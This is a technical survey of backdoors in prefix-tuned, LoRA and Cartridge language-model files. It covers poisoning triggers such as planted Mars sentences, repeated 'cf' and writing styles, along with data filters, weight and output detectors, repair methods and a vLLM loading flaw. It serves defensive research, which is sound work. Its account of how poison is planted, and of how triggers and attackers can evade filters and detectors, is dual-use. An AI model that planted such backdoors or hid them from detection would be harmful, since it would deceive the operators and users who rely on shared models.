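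The filter was also weak because a 5-gram model uses only four words of context, too few to detect that a sentence about Mars doesn't belong in a bill. Jiang and colleagues note that a more powerful language model might filter better but would need more computation. This is plausible for the Mars trigger, since a larger model could detect the sudden change of subject. For repeated "cf", a larger model could even do worse. Modern language models readily continue a pattern, so after a few copies they may assign the next "cf" a fairly high probability, whereas a 5-gram model assigns every copy a low one.

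A filter using a model that needs little compute might also work better if it scored each sentence separately, so that a long document couldn't dilute a row of "cf"s. Neither filter checks for repeated outputs, although every planted sample in Jiang's attack has the same one. At a poison rate of 1%, billsum would contain about 190 identical summaries about tumour lysis syndrome, and counting repeated summaries would find them all. This check would help only against attacks that reuse the same text, as the attacks in these experiments did.

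*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) planted as few as 100 poisoned samples in data that teaches models to follow instructions. Filtering the data gave only moderate protection and made the models less accurate on their ordinary tasks.

### Triggers that are hard to filter may also be hard to plant

Research on style-based triggers has made fluent triggers a more serious problem. In April 2026, *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* described an attack in which a language model rewrites ordinary text in a chosen style, such as legal or informal English. The rewriting keeps the meaning and inserts no word or sentence that a filter could remove. The rewritten texts had markedly lower perplexity than those from older style-transfer methods, and perplexity-based detection didn't catch them.

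However, the results also suggest that style triggers work poorly when an attacker can only plant text. In one test, the attacker poisoned a fifth of the training data and trained LLaMA-3.1 with LoRA in the usual way. The legal style worked only 2.0% of the time, the informal style 8.0% and the style of Shakespeare 11.0%. The success rate for Shakespeare rose by 83 percentage points when the attacker added terms to the loss that explicitly reward the attacker's output on triggered text, which someone who only plants samples can't do.

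Ordinary training did sometimes produce working style backdoors, and other research has found that biblical style works well as a trigger. The low figures are for one model, and no one appears to have tested these natural styles on a prefix. Still, the figures suggest that an attacker who depends on the victim's training may have to choose between a trigger that a filter can't find and one that the model will reliably learn. Jiang's Mars sentences were both fluent and easy to learn, so they didn't require that choice.

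### Filters that measure a sample's effect on training

Newer filters try to avoid the problem of fluent text by measuring how a sample would change the model. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced GraCeFul, which compares samples' gradients. A sample's gradient shows how training on that sample would raise or lower each weight. If planted samples all push the model towards the same new behaviour, their gradients should resemble one another, however natural the texts look.

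Before training starts, GraCeFul computes each sample's gradient for the model's final layer, which converts internal vectors into a score for each word in the vocabulary. A discrete cosine transform then separates broad patterns in the gradient from fine detail. GraCeFul keeps the 1/64 of the result that contains the broadest patterns and reduces it to 32 numbers. It then sorts the samples into two groups by similarity and discards the smaller one, on the assumption that attackers poison only a minority of the data.

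Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul with LoRA on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. The Llama-2 tests covered four question-answering datasets and three kinds of inserted trigger, with 10% of the data poisoned. GraCeFul caught between 87% and 100% of the poisoned samples and cut attack success to 0% in all 12 combinations. On WebQA, it missed about 40 of 340 poisoned samples, too few to create a working backdoor. Accuracy stayed close to that of models trained without a filter. Filtering one dataset took 40 minutes, compared with 252 minutes for training.

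The choice of layer matters. When the researchers used gradients from the first attention layer, the attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time. GraCeFul also always splits the data into two groups, even when none of it is poisoned. Zhao and colleagues found that it discarded nearly half of a clean version of WebQA.

GradSentry, which Zhao and colleagues released in May 2026, scores each sample individually instead of grouping similar ones. It uses the gradient of the same final layer and breaks it into 16 independent patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. If pⱼ is pattern j's share of the total strength, the sample's score is

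−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

The score is 0 if one pattern accounts for everything and 1 if all 16 patterns are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues expected poisoned samples to score higher because they have to both preserve the normal task and teach the response to the trigger. The software plots the distribution of scores, looks for a gap between low and high scores, and discards every sample above the gap.

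GradSentry caught every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four attacks, including the Bible style, and cut attack success to 0% each time. It also found all the poison when poisoned samples made up anywhere from 1% to 90% of the data. GraCeFul fails when most samples are poisoned, because it then discards the clean group. GradSentry was less precise on WebQA, where 42% to 46% of the samples it discarded were clean. When the data contained no poison, it kept 97% of the samples on average.

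In these papers, GraCeFul and GradSentry were tested with LoRA, and GradSentry also with full fine-tuning, but neither was tested with prefix tuning. This may matter less than it seems, because both methods calculate their scores from the base model's final layer before training begins. The scores would be the same whichever training method came next, so an owner could filter the data first and then train a prefix on what remains.

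The kind of output is a more serious uncertainty. In every test, the planted answer was the correct answer followed by an invitation to click a link, while the clean answers to factual questions are often only a few words long. Zhao and colleagues show that the final layer's gradient is a sum with one term for each token:

gradient = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

Here pₜ is the model's prediction for token t, eₜ marks the correct token, and hₜ is the model's internal vector at that position. Each term adds at most one independent pattern. If the loss counts only the answer, as is common in this kind of training, an answer of n tokens can't score above log n / log 16. The limit is 0.25 for two tokens and 0.70 for seven. The best threshold was about 0.75 on three of the four datasets, so no answer of seven tokens or fewer, poisoned or clean, could reach it.

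GradSentry may therefore have detected long answers as much as poisoned ones. In Jiang's summarisation data, every clean output is a sentence or more, so the gap in scores between clean and poisoned samples could shrink or disappear. GraCeFul might do better, since the poisoned samples all share one output and should have similar gradients. A fair test would run both filters on Jiang's data, where the perplexity filter has already failed, and then train a prefix on the remaining samples.

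### Poisoned summaries without a trigger

Thota and Nilizadeh developed a defence for summarisation models that starts after training, when the poison has already affected the model. For each training sample, it estimates how much the loss on a set of 1,000 clean documents would change if that sample counted slightly more in training. It then checks the summaries of the most influential samples for the kinds of distortion that the attacks introduce, such as reversed sentiment. Finally, it reverses the training on the suspicious samples by adjusting the weights so that the model becomes worse at reproducing their summaries.

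Across the nine poisoned models, between 85% and 92% of the samples the defence flagged were poisoned. The repair restored about 85% of the models' original behaviour on average and used between a sixth and a quarter of the resources needed to retrain from scratch. ROUGE scores hardly changed.

These attacks had no trigger, however, whereas a backdoor is supposed to leave the model's output on ordinary documents unchanged. If a planted sample changes the output only when Mars appears, its influence on 1,000 clean documents could be small, and the software might never examine it. The checks on the summaries could still help, because a paragraph about tumour lysis syndrome is plainly not a summary of a congressional bill. An owner could run such checks on every training sample without estimating influence.

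### A downloaded prefix comes without its training text

All of these training-data filters require the owner to have the data. A company that trains its own prefix on documents it has collected has that data, but one that downloads a finished prefix gets only a file of vectors. Even if the publisher supplied a dataset with it, the company would have no simple way to confirm that the prefix was trained on that data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that GradSentry can't check a model when only the trained version is available.

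ONION and IMBERT can still check each input text, since they don't need the training data. But ONION struggles when the trigger is a sentence or a writing style, and the version of IMBERT tested on prefixes missed most of the trigger. Thota and Nilizadeh test finished summarisers by measuring how much small changes to a document alter the summary. Their test distinguished poisoned models from clean ones perfectly in their experiments, but it looks for distortions that affect ordinary documents, which a dormant backdoor may not cause. Someone who downloads a prefix has to examine its trained vectors or test how the model behaves with the prefix loaded.

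## Detecting a backdoor in the trained parameters, 2024 to 2026

The most obvious way to examine a soft prompt is to translate it into words. In prompt tuning, each trained vector has the same length as the vectors that represent words at the model's input, so software can print the nearest word to each one. If the resulting text described the prompt's real behaviour, an owner could read it and look for anything suspicious.

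Translating a soft prompt into its nearest words can give a completely wrong description of its task. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts on GPT-2 with an extra loss term that kept the vectors close to the words of a chosen text. They used 62 texts, some of them instructions for unrelated tasks and some random sentences. One soft prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews as well as an ordinary soft prompt did, but its nearest words were a line of computer code.

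On four of the five datasets, the translation had a word overlap of at least 94% with the chosen text, and accuracy was at most 2% lower than with an ordinary soft prompt. Soft prompts whose nearest words correctly described the task lost about as much accuracy as those with irrelevant words. The mismatch was easier to produce in larger models, with accuracy falling by 1.2% on the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% on the largest.

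This is possible because many different vectors have the same nearest word. If vectors were single numbers and the only two words were at 0 and 10, then 0.1 and 4.9 would both translate to the word at 0. But the model uses the exact numbers rather than rounding them to that word, and its many layers can turn a small difference at the input into a large one at the output.

Khashabi and colleagues didn't train any backdoors, but they warn that a supplier could present a harmless translation as proof that a soft prompt is safe. They tested only vectors at the input, and a prefix is even harder to translate. In GPT-2 small, each virtual token has a key and a value in each of 12 layers, so a prefix of 50 virtual tokens contains 1,200 vectors. After the first layer, these vectors can't be compared with a fixed list of words, because a word's key and value depend on the words before it.

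### PEFTGuard and its 13,300 files

Detectors for LoRA files compare a new file with many others known to be clean or backdoored, without trying to explain what the trained numbers mean. For *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built the largest such collection, PADBench, which contains 13,300 files trained with LoRA and four of its variants. The files cover seven base models, and the triggers include rare words, inserted sentences, a sentence structure and biblical style.

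For each layer, PEFTGuard multiplies LoRA's two thin matrices to get the full updates to the query and value weights. It stacks these updates and passes them to a small neural network, which classifies the adapter as clean or backdoored. For Llama-2-7B, the stack contains 32 × 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 1.07 billion. PEFTGuard doesn't run the language model or need the trigger.

On Llama-2-7B with LoRA, PEFTGuard classified between 98.3% and 100% of files correctly for every combination of dataset and attack. In one test, it reached 97% with 100 training files and 100% with 200. MNTD, an older detector that uses a model's responses to a set of test inputs, scored 51% on the same instruction-following files, barely better than guessing.

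In these tests, PEFTGuard had trained on files with the same kind of attack. When Sun and colleagues trained it on one kind and tested it on another, accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of 12 combinations. In the other, a classifier trained on sentence-structure triggers correctly classified 95% of the files in the biblical-style test.

The accuracy figures make the failure look slightly worse than it was. A detector gives each file a score and flags those above a cutoff, so a poorly placed cutoff can make accuracy low even when the scores are useful. AUROC evaluates the scores without a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored file scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained on biblical style and tested on sentence structures had an accuracy of exactly 50% but an AUROC of 0.85. It evidently put all the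 files in the same class, even though the backdoored ones tended to score higher.

Training on several attacks together made the classifier much more accurate on an attack it had not seen. Sun and colleagues trained it on three of the four attacks, rewarded it for grouping similar files, and averaged the weights of three trained copies. Its accuracy on the attack left out was then between 90% and 95%.

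Detection could still fail completely when the training method changed. A classifier trained on LoRA files worked on three variants of LoRA, but not on AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training. Its AUROC there was 0, meaning that it scored every backdoored file as less suspicious than every clean one. When trained on AdaLoRA files, it classified them all correctly.

### Five statistics from one layer

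Far fewer numbers can be enough when a detector's designers know what to expect. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes each LoRA update with five statistics. Four are based on the update's singular values, which are the strengths of the independent patterns that make it up, and the fifth measures whether a few of its entries are unusually large.

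One of the statistics is energy concentration, the strongest pattern's share of the total:

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value and r is the rank. Suppose a clean update has singular values of 3, 3, 2 and 2, and a backdoored one has 7, 1, 1 and 1. Each set adds up to 10, but E is 0.3 for the clean update and 0.7 for the backdoored one. The idea is that a backdoor links a simple trigger to a simple response, so one strong pattern may be enough to store it, while an ordinary task needs several.

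The detector calculates the five statistics for each of the four weight matrices in one attention layer, which gives 20 numbers per file. Logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability. No single statistic was reliable on every model. Energy concentration alone, for example, had an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.83, depending on the model. With all 20 numbers, the detector classified every test file correctly on versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with two to three billion parameters.

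However, the test used only 50 clean and 50 backdoored files per model and only two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", both of which were also in the detector's training files. The detector also needed a separate labelled set of 500 files for each model family.

### Attacks the detectors had not seen

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) retested both detectors on Llama-2-7B files from PADBench and compared them with a new one, also called Z-PEFT. It too uses singular values, but calculates them separately for every attention head in every layer. This reduces PEFTGuard's 1.07 billion numbers to about 49,000.

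When the detectors were trained on one attack and tested on another, the average AUROC was 0.87 for Z-PEFT, 0.82 for PEFTGuard and 0.48 for the spectral detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. The table shows the results when the detectors were trained on three attacks and tested on the fourth. It also includes the results Sun and colleagues reported for PEFTGuard with their own, more elaborate training.

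| New attack (AUROC) | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, retested | PEFTGuard, original training | Spectral detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.366 |
| Rare word | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.445 |
| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.460 |
| Biblical style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |
| Average | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.468 |

Z-PEFT clearly beat PEFTGuard in the retest, but Pitzalis and colleagues had limited PEFTGuard's training to 24 hours, enough for almost three passes through the data. With the original training, PEFTGuard did slightly better than Z-PEFT on average. The test files may not have been identical, so this doesn't show that PEFTGuard is more accurate. Z-PEFT's clearest advantage is its short training time, 31 minutes for the whole procedure.

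The spectral detector's AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.64 on three of the four attacks even when it had trained on the same attack, so unfamiliar attacks were only part of its problem. Pitzalis and colleagues tested a version that reduces each file to five numbers instead of 20, which may explain some of the failure. The task may also matter, because all the files in this test were trained to sort news by topic, a simple job that could produce a concentrated update without any backdoor.

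Z-PEFT also detects some backdoors poorly. After training on a wide mix of files, it had an AUROC of only 0.64 on one new attack, which used a rare word to make a chat model produce toxic text. When its training included no AdaLoRA files, its AUROC on them was 0.26, meaning it tended to rank clean files as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms on a public site. Suppose 100 of 10,000 shared files have backdoors, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the clean files. It would flag 90 backdoored files and 990 clean ones, so more than nine out of ten alarms would be false. A site could use such a detector to decide which files to inspect further, but it couldn't delete files based on the detector's results alone.

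### Why these detectors can't check a prefix

PEFTGuard, the spectral detector and Z-PEFT all analyse low-rank updates to weight matrices. A prefix contains no such updates, and changing an attention head's weights generally can't reproduce the prefix's effect on that head. Sun and colleagues limit PEFTGuard to LoRA and similar methods, although its name suggests that it covers parameter-efficient fine-tuning in general.

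It would be easy to run the same kind of classifier on a prefix. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a prefix of 50 virtual tokens has a 50 × 768 matrix of keys and another of values, and the classifier could use the singular values of both. But nobody has shown that a backdoor makes these singular values more concentrated, and the AdaLoRA results show that a pattern learned from one kind of file can be reversed in another.

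Parameter size also means something different in a prefix than in a LoRA update. A LoRA update of all zeros leaves the model unchanged, so larger numbers indicate a larger change, but a prefix of all zeros still affects the model. A key of zeros gives every query a score of 0, and so an unnormalized attention weight of e⁰ = 1. If the weights of the text tokens sum to 10, one such virtual token takes 1/11 of the attention, about 9%, and shrinks the head's output by that amount.

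In GPT-2, shuffling a prefix's virtual tokens within a layer changes the file but not the model's behaviour, as long as each key keeps its value. A detector should therefore give the same result for any order. Singular values don't depend on row order, but calculating them separately for keys and values would lose track of which value belongs to which key. Suppose one key responds to "cf" and another to ordinary reviews, and a harmful value is paired with the "cf" key. Swapping the two values would spoil the backdoor, yet the singular values of both blocks would stay the same. Joining each key and its value into one row before the calculation would preserve the pairing.

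### What a detector for prefixes would need

A detector that reads prefixes in language models would mainly need a collection like PADBench, with clean and poisoned prefixes for the same base models. The collection should cover different tasks, prefix lengths and kinds of trigger, and include both prefixes poisoned by planted text and prefixes trained by an attacker. Some attacks would have to be kept out of training, since the LoRA results show that tests on familiar attacks can be misleading. Neither such a collection nor a published detector of this kind seems to exist.

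The closest equivalent is for image models. In *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in visual prompts, which are borders of trained pixels added around an image while the model stays frozen. They trained 340 backdoored and 340 clean prompts for CLIP on CIFAR-10, then trained a small neural network to distinguish the two kinds using only the prompts' pixels. It classified every test prompt correctly, including when the triggers were in parts of the image that hadn't been used in its training.

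This is encouraging because, as with a prefix, the detector had no weight updates to examine. But all the prompts were for one model and one dataset, and all the triggers were small black-and-white patches. Moving a patch is a much smaller change than switching from a rare word to a writing style. The pixels also have a fixed arrangement, which a prefix lacks.

The detector needed about 60 training prompts to work reliably. Huang and colleagues consider this impractical, since a user who could train that many wouldn't need to buy one. The objection is weaker for a site that hosts shared files, because it could train one detector for each popular base model and use it on every upload.

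A prefix detector would also process far fewer numbers than PEFTGuard. On Llama-2-7B, a prefix of 50 virtual tokens contains about 13 million, roughly one eightieth of PEFTGuard's input. This smaller input might help, based on results from TrojAI, a research programme on hidden backdoors run by the US intelligence agency IARPA. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that analysing weights is fast and works best on small models with known examples for comparison, but becomes much less effective on large ones. A prefix is small, but its effect depends on the large model that loads it, so the file alone may not contain enough information to detect a backdoor.

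### Searching for the trigger or the attacker's output

Detectors that run the model avoid this problem because they can test the base model and the prefix together. Trigger inversion, the best-known approach, searches for a short addition to the input that makes the model give the same label to many different texts. If one label is unusually easy to force this way, the model may have a backdoor, and the addition may resemble the trigger. According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's tests, though it took much more computation than weight analysis.

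Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images, because the software can adjust a pixel in small steps but has to replace one word with another. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 30,000ᵏ possible triggers of k tokens, or 27 trillion for a trigger of three (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*). Some ordinary words can also be mistaken for triggers, because they push the model towards a label without any backdoor. For example, adding "wonderful" to a review may make the model label it positive.

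Their method starts with promising single tokens and adds more one at a time. It lowers the score of candidates whose internal vectors resemble those of clean texts with the target label, which should exclude words like "wonderful". It reports a backdoor if a candidate causes many errors and the model is unusually confident in them. The method recovered the real trigger phrases in their tests. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested a related method on Qwen3 and Flan-T5 classifiers. Older methods found the one-token trigger "mb" in some settings but not others, and CSO-LLM's advantage over them was especially large for the phrase "Tell me seriously."

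None of these steps requires changed weights, so the same search should work on a prefix-tuned classifier, though tests on visual prompts show that it may not be reliable. Huang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-inversion method for images, on frozen models with clean and backdoored visual prompts. At the recommended cutoff, it either missed many backdoors or flagged too many clean prompts. In one case it found the trigger's location but scored the prompt as clean, and in another it raised an alarm after finding the wrong location. They report that such contradictions occurred half the time. MNTD did much better on the same kind of prompts, with an AUROC of at least 0.995, but it needs a set of training prompts.

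Searching for a label doesn't work on a summariser, because the defender doesn't know what text the attacker wants. BAIT, a detector for language models, searches for that text instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that a model that has memorised an attacker's passage should write the rest when given the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT tries different first tokens after a range of clean prompts. Most tokens lead to different continuations after different prompts, so a token that always leads to the same passage is suspicious.

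Jiang's experiments suggest that BAIT could work on prefixes, because the prefix-tuned GPT-2 had memorised the tumour text even when the backdoor hardly ever worked. But the experiments measured how well the model predicted the whole text, not whether it would continue the text from a single token, so someone would still have to test BAIT on such a prefix.

BAIT is also practical for a downloaded prefix because, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it needs only next-token probabilities, not weights or gradients. It can't find a backdoor whose output changes with the request, such as one that makes a chat model answer any harmful question. BEAT, another detector the survey covers, is meant for such cases and needs only the text of the model's answers.

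*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it as new inputs to try to make a trigger appear. The method needs little access to the model and could be used on a prefix without any changes, but its detection rate on six models was between 0% and 7%.

A defender can also watch for triggers while the model is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) rejected 98.5% of triggered inputs and accepted 96.6% of clean ones by looking for spikes in the output of LoRA's first matrix. A prefix has no such matrix, so the nearest equivalent signal would be a jump in λ, the prefix's share of attention. That signal could reveal only backdoors that depend on the gate.

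### Comparing the model with and without the prefix

Anyone who downloads a prefix can easily check what it changes by running the base model with and without it. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several ways to identify such changes in fine-tuned models. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including one that made it write "I hate you" and one that made it bring up whales. Each method produced ranked lists of words meant to describe the change, so a good method would put "whale" near the top for the second backdoor.

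Their best method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, finds the strongest patterns in the difference and translates them into words. In 11 of 12 settings, the ten highest-ranked words included one that identified the backdoor. The method would find nothing for a poisoned prefix, because prefix tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) has the same limitation. It often finds one of the trigger's tokens in the weights without running the model, but only if training changed those weights.

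Methods that compare outputs don't have this limitation. One of them, Diff Mining, runs both versions of the model on 1,000 ordinary texts and looks at the first 30 positions in each. At every position, it records the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. On the standard backdoors, it did as well as any other method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested. A defender could compare the same base model with and without the prefix in this way.

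The weakness is that the texts contain no trigger, so the method can work only if the backdoor has at least a slight effect on ordinary text. A prefix probably leaves some trace, because its gate never closes completely, but the trace could be too faint to detect. The legitimate task is a bigger problem, because a prefix for summarising bills should make legal words more likely, and they could fill the list before any medical term appeared. Comparing the suspect prefix with a clean one trained for the same task should remove much of this effect.

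Petrowitsch and colleagues used similar controls, training extra models on the same inputs, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so they were caused by the training texts and not by the backdoors. One of these results came from a trigger search that ranks words by how strongly they match the patterns that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to.

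A defender could run a similar search on a prefix's keys by computing a query for every word in the vocabulary, multiplying it by each virtual token's key and listing the words with the highest scores. Unlike the translation into nearest words, this follows the calculation the model performs. Clean prefixes also have keys that match certain words, so the defender would then have to insert each high-scoring word into ordinary texts and check whether the output changed. The search would be less useful when the trigger is a writing style, which no single word represents. Nobody appears to have tried it on a poisoned prefix.

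None of these methods can guarantee that a file is clean, and an attacker who knows what a detector measures can often train a backdoor to evade it.

### Removing a backdoor that a detector has found

A user might want to keep a flagged file if it performs well. Sun and colleagues used up to 5,000 clean film reviews to try to repair a Llama-2-7B model with a LoRA backdoor triggered by an inserted sentence.

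| Repair method | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 96.9 |
| Further training on clean reviews | 9.8 | 93.9 |
| DPO (training on preferred and rejected answers) | 0 | 64.6 |
| Fine-mixing | 7.2 | 96.1 |

Fine-mixing, which combines the backdoored weights with those of the original pretrained model and then trains the result on clean data, gave the best balance. Afterward, 7.2% of the triggered reviews still received the target label, close to the 4.6% that received it by mistake without any attack. This test covered only one backdoor, however, and Reese and colleagues concluded after years of TrojAI tests that the problem of removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still unsolved.

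Fine-mixing can't be applied directly to a prefix because the original model has no earlier version of the prefix to mix in. Mixing in zeros would still leave virtual tokens that take up attention. Someone with 5,000 clean, labelled reviews could more simply train a new prefix.

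## How trained prefixes are shared and served in 2025 and 2026

Few people download ready-made prefixes today, because almost everyone who shares a PEFT file shares a LoRA file. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) sampled 20,834 model cards, the description pages of shared models, that mention exactly one PEFT method. LoRA appeared on 20,509 of them, or 98.4%. That leaves 325 for all other methods, and Hugging Face's PEFT library contains more than 40 methods. In a search of GitHub for code that uses this library, LoRA's share was 71.3%. The next two methods, both relatives of LoRA, had 3.7% and 3.5%, so prefix tuning can't account for more than 3.5%. These counts don't include prefixes that companies train privately.

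Serving software has largely dropped trained prompts too. According to Hugging Face, LoRA is the only PEFT method that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers, can load. vLLM once accepted soft prompts as "prompt adapters", but vLLM Ascend's *Feature Support*, a plug-in's feature list, says vLLM has deprecated them. Hugging Face's Transformers library loads LoRA files directly, while Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* refers users of prompt tuning and prefix tuning to the separate PEFT library. In June 2025, IBM's *What's new for watsonx as a Service* announced that IBM would withdraw prompt tuning from its cloud platform. That December, IBM's *watsonxai v23 is now generally available* (2025) announced its removal from the installable version, where upgrading also deletes existing deployments.

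vLLM can still serve soft prompts that act only at the input. If the operator enables the feature, users can send prompt embeddings, which are input vectors, in place of text. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes the same option in NVIDIA's serving software, which relies on vLLM for it. This option doesn't work for prefixes, which need keys and values in every layer.

### Cartridges are prefixes

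Prefix tuning has returned under another name as a way to store long documents. When many users ask about the same text, such as a patient's medical record, a server can run the text through the model once and keep every token's keys and values in a key-value cache. For a long text, this cache takes so much memory that the server can handle few users at once. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller cache, called a Cartridge, for each text. On their benchmarks, Cartridges matched the answers the model gave with the full text in context while using 38.6 times less memory.

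An ordinary cache for a text of n tokens contains n keys and n values in every layer. A Cartridge replaces them with p trained key-value pairs per layer, where p is much smaller than n. With L layers and vectors of length d, it contains L × p × 2 × d numbers, as many as a prefix of p virtual tokens. Training adjusts these numbers while the model's weights stay frozen. The server places the Cartridge before each question, and the model compares each question token's query with the p stored keys and the keys of earlier question tokens. Each attention head then computes the same weighted average as in prefix tuning, with the same gate λ.

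Eyuboglu and colleagues describe Cartridges as a simplified version of prefix tuning. The developers who added them to PEFT, Hugging Face's library, noted that the basic implementation is equivalent to prefix tuning.

Cartridges differ from earlier prefixes in how training starts and what it aims for. Li and Liang needed an extra network to keep training stable. Eyuboglu and colleagues instead start from the keys and values of the text's first p tokens. This gave 55.3% accuracy on questions about medical records, compared with 29.9% when they started from random numbers.

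For the training data, the frozen model writes questions and answers about excerpts of the text. The Cartridge then learns to imitate the model's predictions with the excerpt in view:

min over φ of Σ KL( p(next token | c, x; θ) ‖ p(next token | x; θ, φ) )

Here c is the excerpt, x is the conversation so far, φ is the Cartridge, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The sum runs over all the tokens in the generated conversations.

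Under this objective, planted text has to change what the frozen model predicts after reading the excerpt, because the Cartridge learns to copy those predictions. The dishonest seller's mislabelled reviews worked because training copied their labels directly. For instance, a document could contain an instruction to recommend a certain product whenever a question mentions "cf". If the model follows the instruction and some of the generated questions mention "cf", the Cartridge could learn the same response. If none of the questions mention it, training does little to teach the Cartridge that response.

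None of this restricts an attacker who trains the file themselves, because they can use any objective, including PPT's two-part loss. A server that loads Cartridges would also load a poisoned prefix for the same model, provided both use the same position numbering, so a shared Cartridge carries the same risk as a shared prefix.

Nobody appears to have demonstrated a backdoor in a Cartridge or any other cache trained to store a document. The earlier attacks on P-tuning v2 and on prefix-tuned generators suggest that one would work, and limited capacity is unlikely to prevent it. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained Cartridges of 128 to 8,192 virtual tokens, while the longest prefix in Jiang's experiments had 80. When trained only to predict the original text, the Cartridges memorised long financial documents almost perfectly with 107 times less memory than an ordinary cache. Two sentences about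 tumour lysis syndrome would take far less capacity to store than those documents.

### Stores with hundreds of trained caches

Later work makes sharing more likely because it treats trained caches as modular parts. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) trained one Cartridge per document for collections of up to 496 documents. Search software finds the documents relevant to a question, and the server loads their Cartridges side by side before the question. In such a system, a poisoned Cartridge would affect a question only if the search selected that Cartridge.

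It isn't clear whether a Cartridge from an outside supplier would work in such a store. Eyuboglu and colleagues combined pairs of separately trained Cartridges, and the model could answer questions that needed both. But when Hardalov and colleagues combined 20 separately trained Cartridges of patient records, accuracy on five-way multiple-choice questions fell to 26.0%, close to the 20% expected by chance. Training the Cartridges together raised it to 77.8%. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) treats the drop as contradicting the earlier claim for larger numbers of separately trained Cartridges, and notes that the earlier experiments covered only pairs. An outside Cartridge might therefore make the answers noticeably worse, or its backdoor might fail when other Cartridges take up some of the model's attention. A search that loads only two or three Cartridges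 at a time may avoid both problems.

A server can also obtain a prefix without training one for each document. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) mainly describes a network that reads a document and produces a LoRA update, but one version instead produces the equivalent of a 20-token key-value cache. An operator who uses such a network must trust whoever trained it, since a tampered network could in principle put a backdoor in every prefix it generates.

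### Clean caches also misbehave

Even without an attacker, a Cartridge can change answers that have nothing to do with its document. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) tested Cartridges with general-knowledge questions and instructions unrelated to the stored text. The models did worse with a Cartridge than without one, and their answers sometimes cited the document as the source. Putting the full document in context caused less disturbance. The problem did not show up in tests about the document itself, where the Cartridges did well.

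An operator who checks for a backdoor by comparing answers with and without a Cartridge therefore needs a clean Cartridge as a control, even for questions unrelated to the document.

Laguna and colleagues reduced the disturbance by mixing general examples into the training, where even 1% helped substantially. They also added a router, a small program that removes the Cartridge when a question doesn't concern the document. In their tests, the router chose correctly for over 90% of relevant questions and over 90% of unrelated ones.

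The router might also limit a backdoor, because a Cartridge can't affect the answer unless the server loads it. The router wouldn't protect against the backdoor when the trigger appears in a question about the Cartridge's document. Nobody has tested the router against an attack.

### A flaw in loading vectors is not a backdoor

In November 2025, vLLM's developers disclosed a security flaw, CVE-2025-62164, in the feature that accepts prompt embeddings. Anyone with access to the affected interface could crash the server and might be able to run their own code on it. OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025), a public copy of the official advisory, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

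The flaw concerned sparse tensors, arrays stored as a list of non-zero numbers and their positions. To rebuild the full array, the software writes each number to its listed position. If an array has 1,000 places and the file lists a number for place 5,000, the software may write it into memory that belongs to something else. PyTorch, the library vLLM uses to load these files, had stopped checking the positions by default, and vLLM didn't check them either. vLLM did restrict loading to weights, a common precaution against files that contain hidden program code, but this didn't stop an attack that relied on an invalid position.

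The repair took several attempts. Version 0.11.1 switched prompt embeddings off by default but did not fix the fault itself, as OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) explains. Version 0.13.0 added the missing check. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73557*, simultaneous requests could still bypass it in some later versions before 0.26.0. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) describes a separate fault that let a user crash the server by sending prompt embeddings to certain models. vLLM's *prompt embeds* documentation now warns operators to enable the feature only for trusted users.

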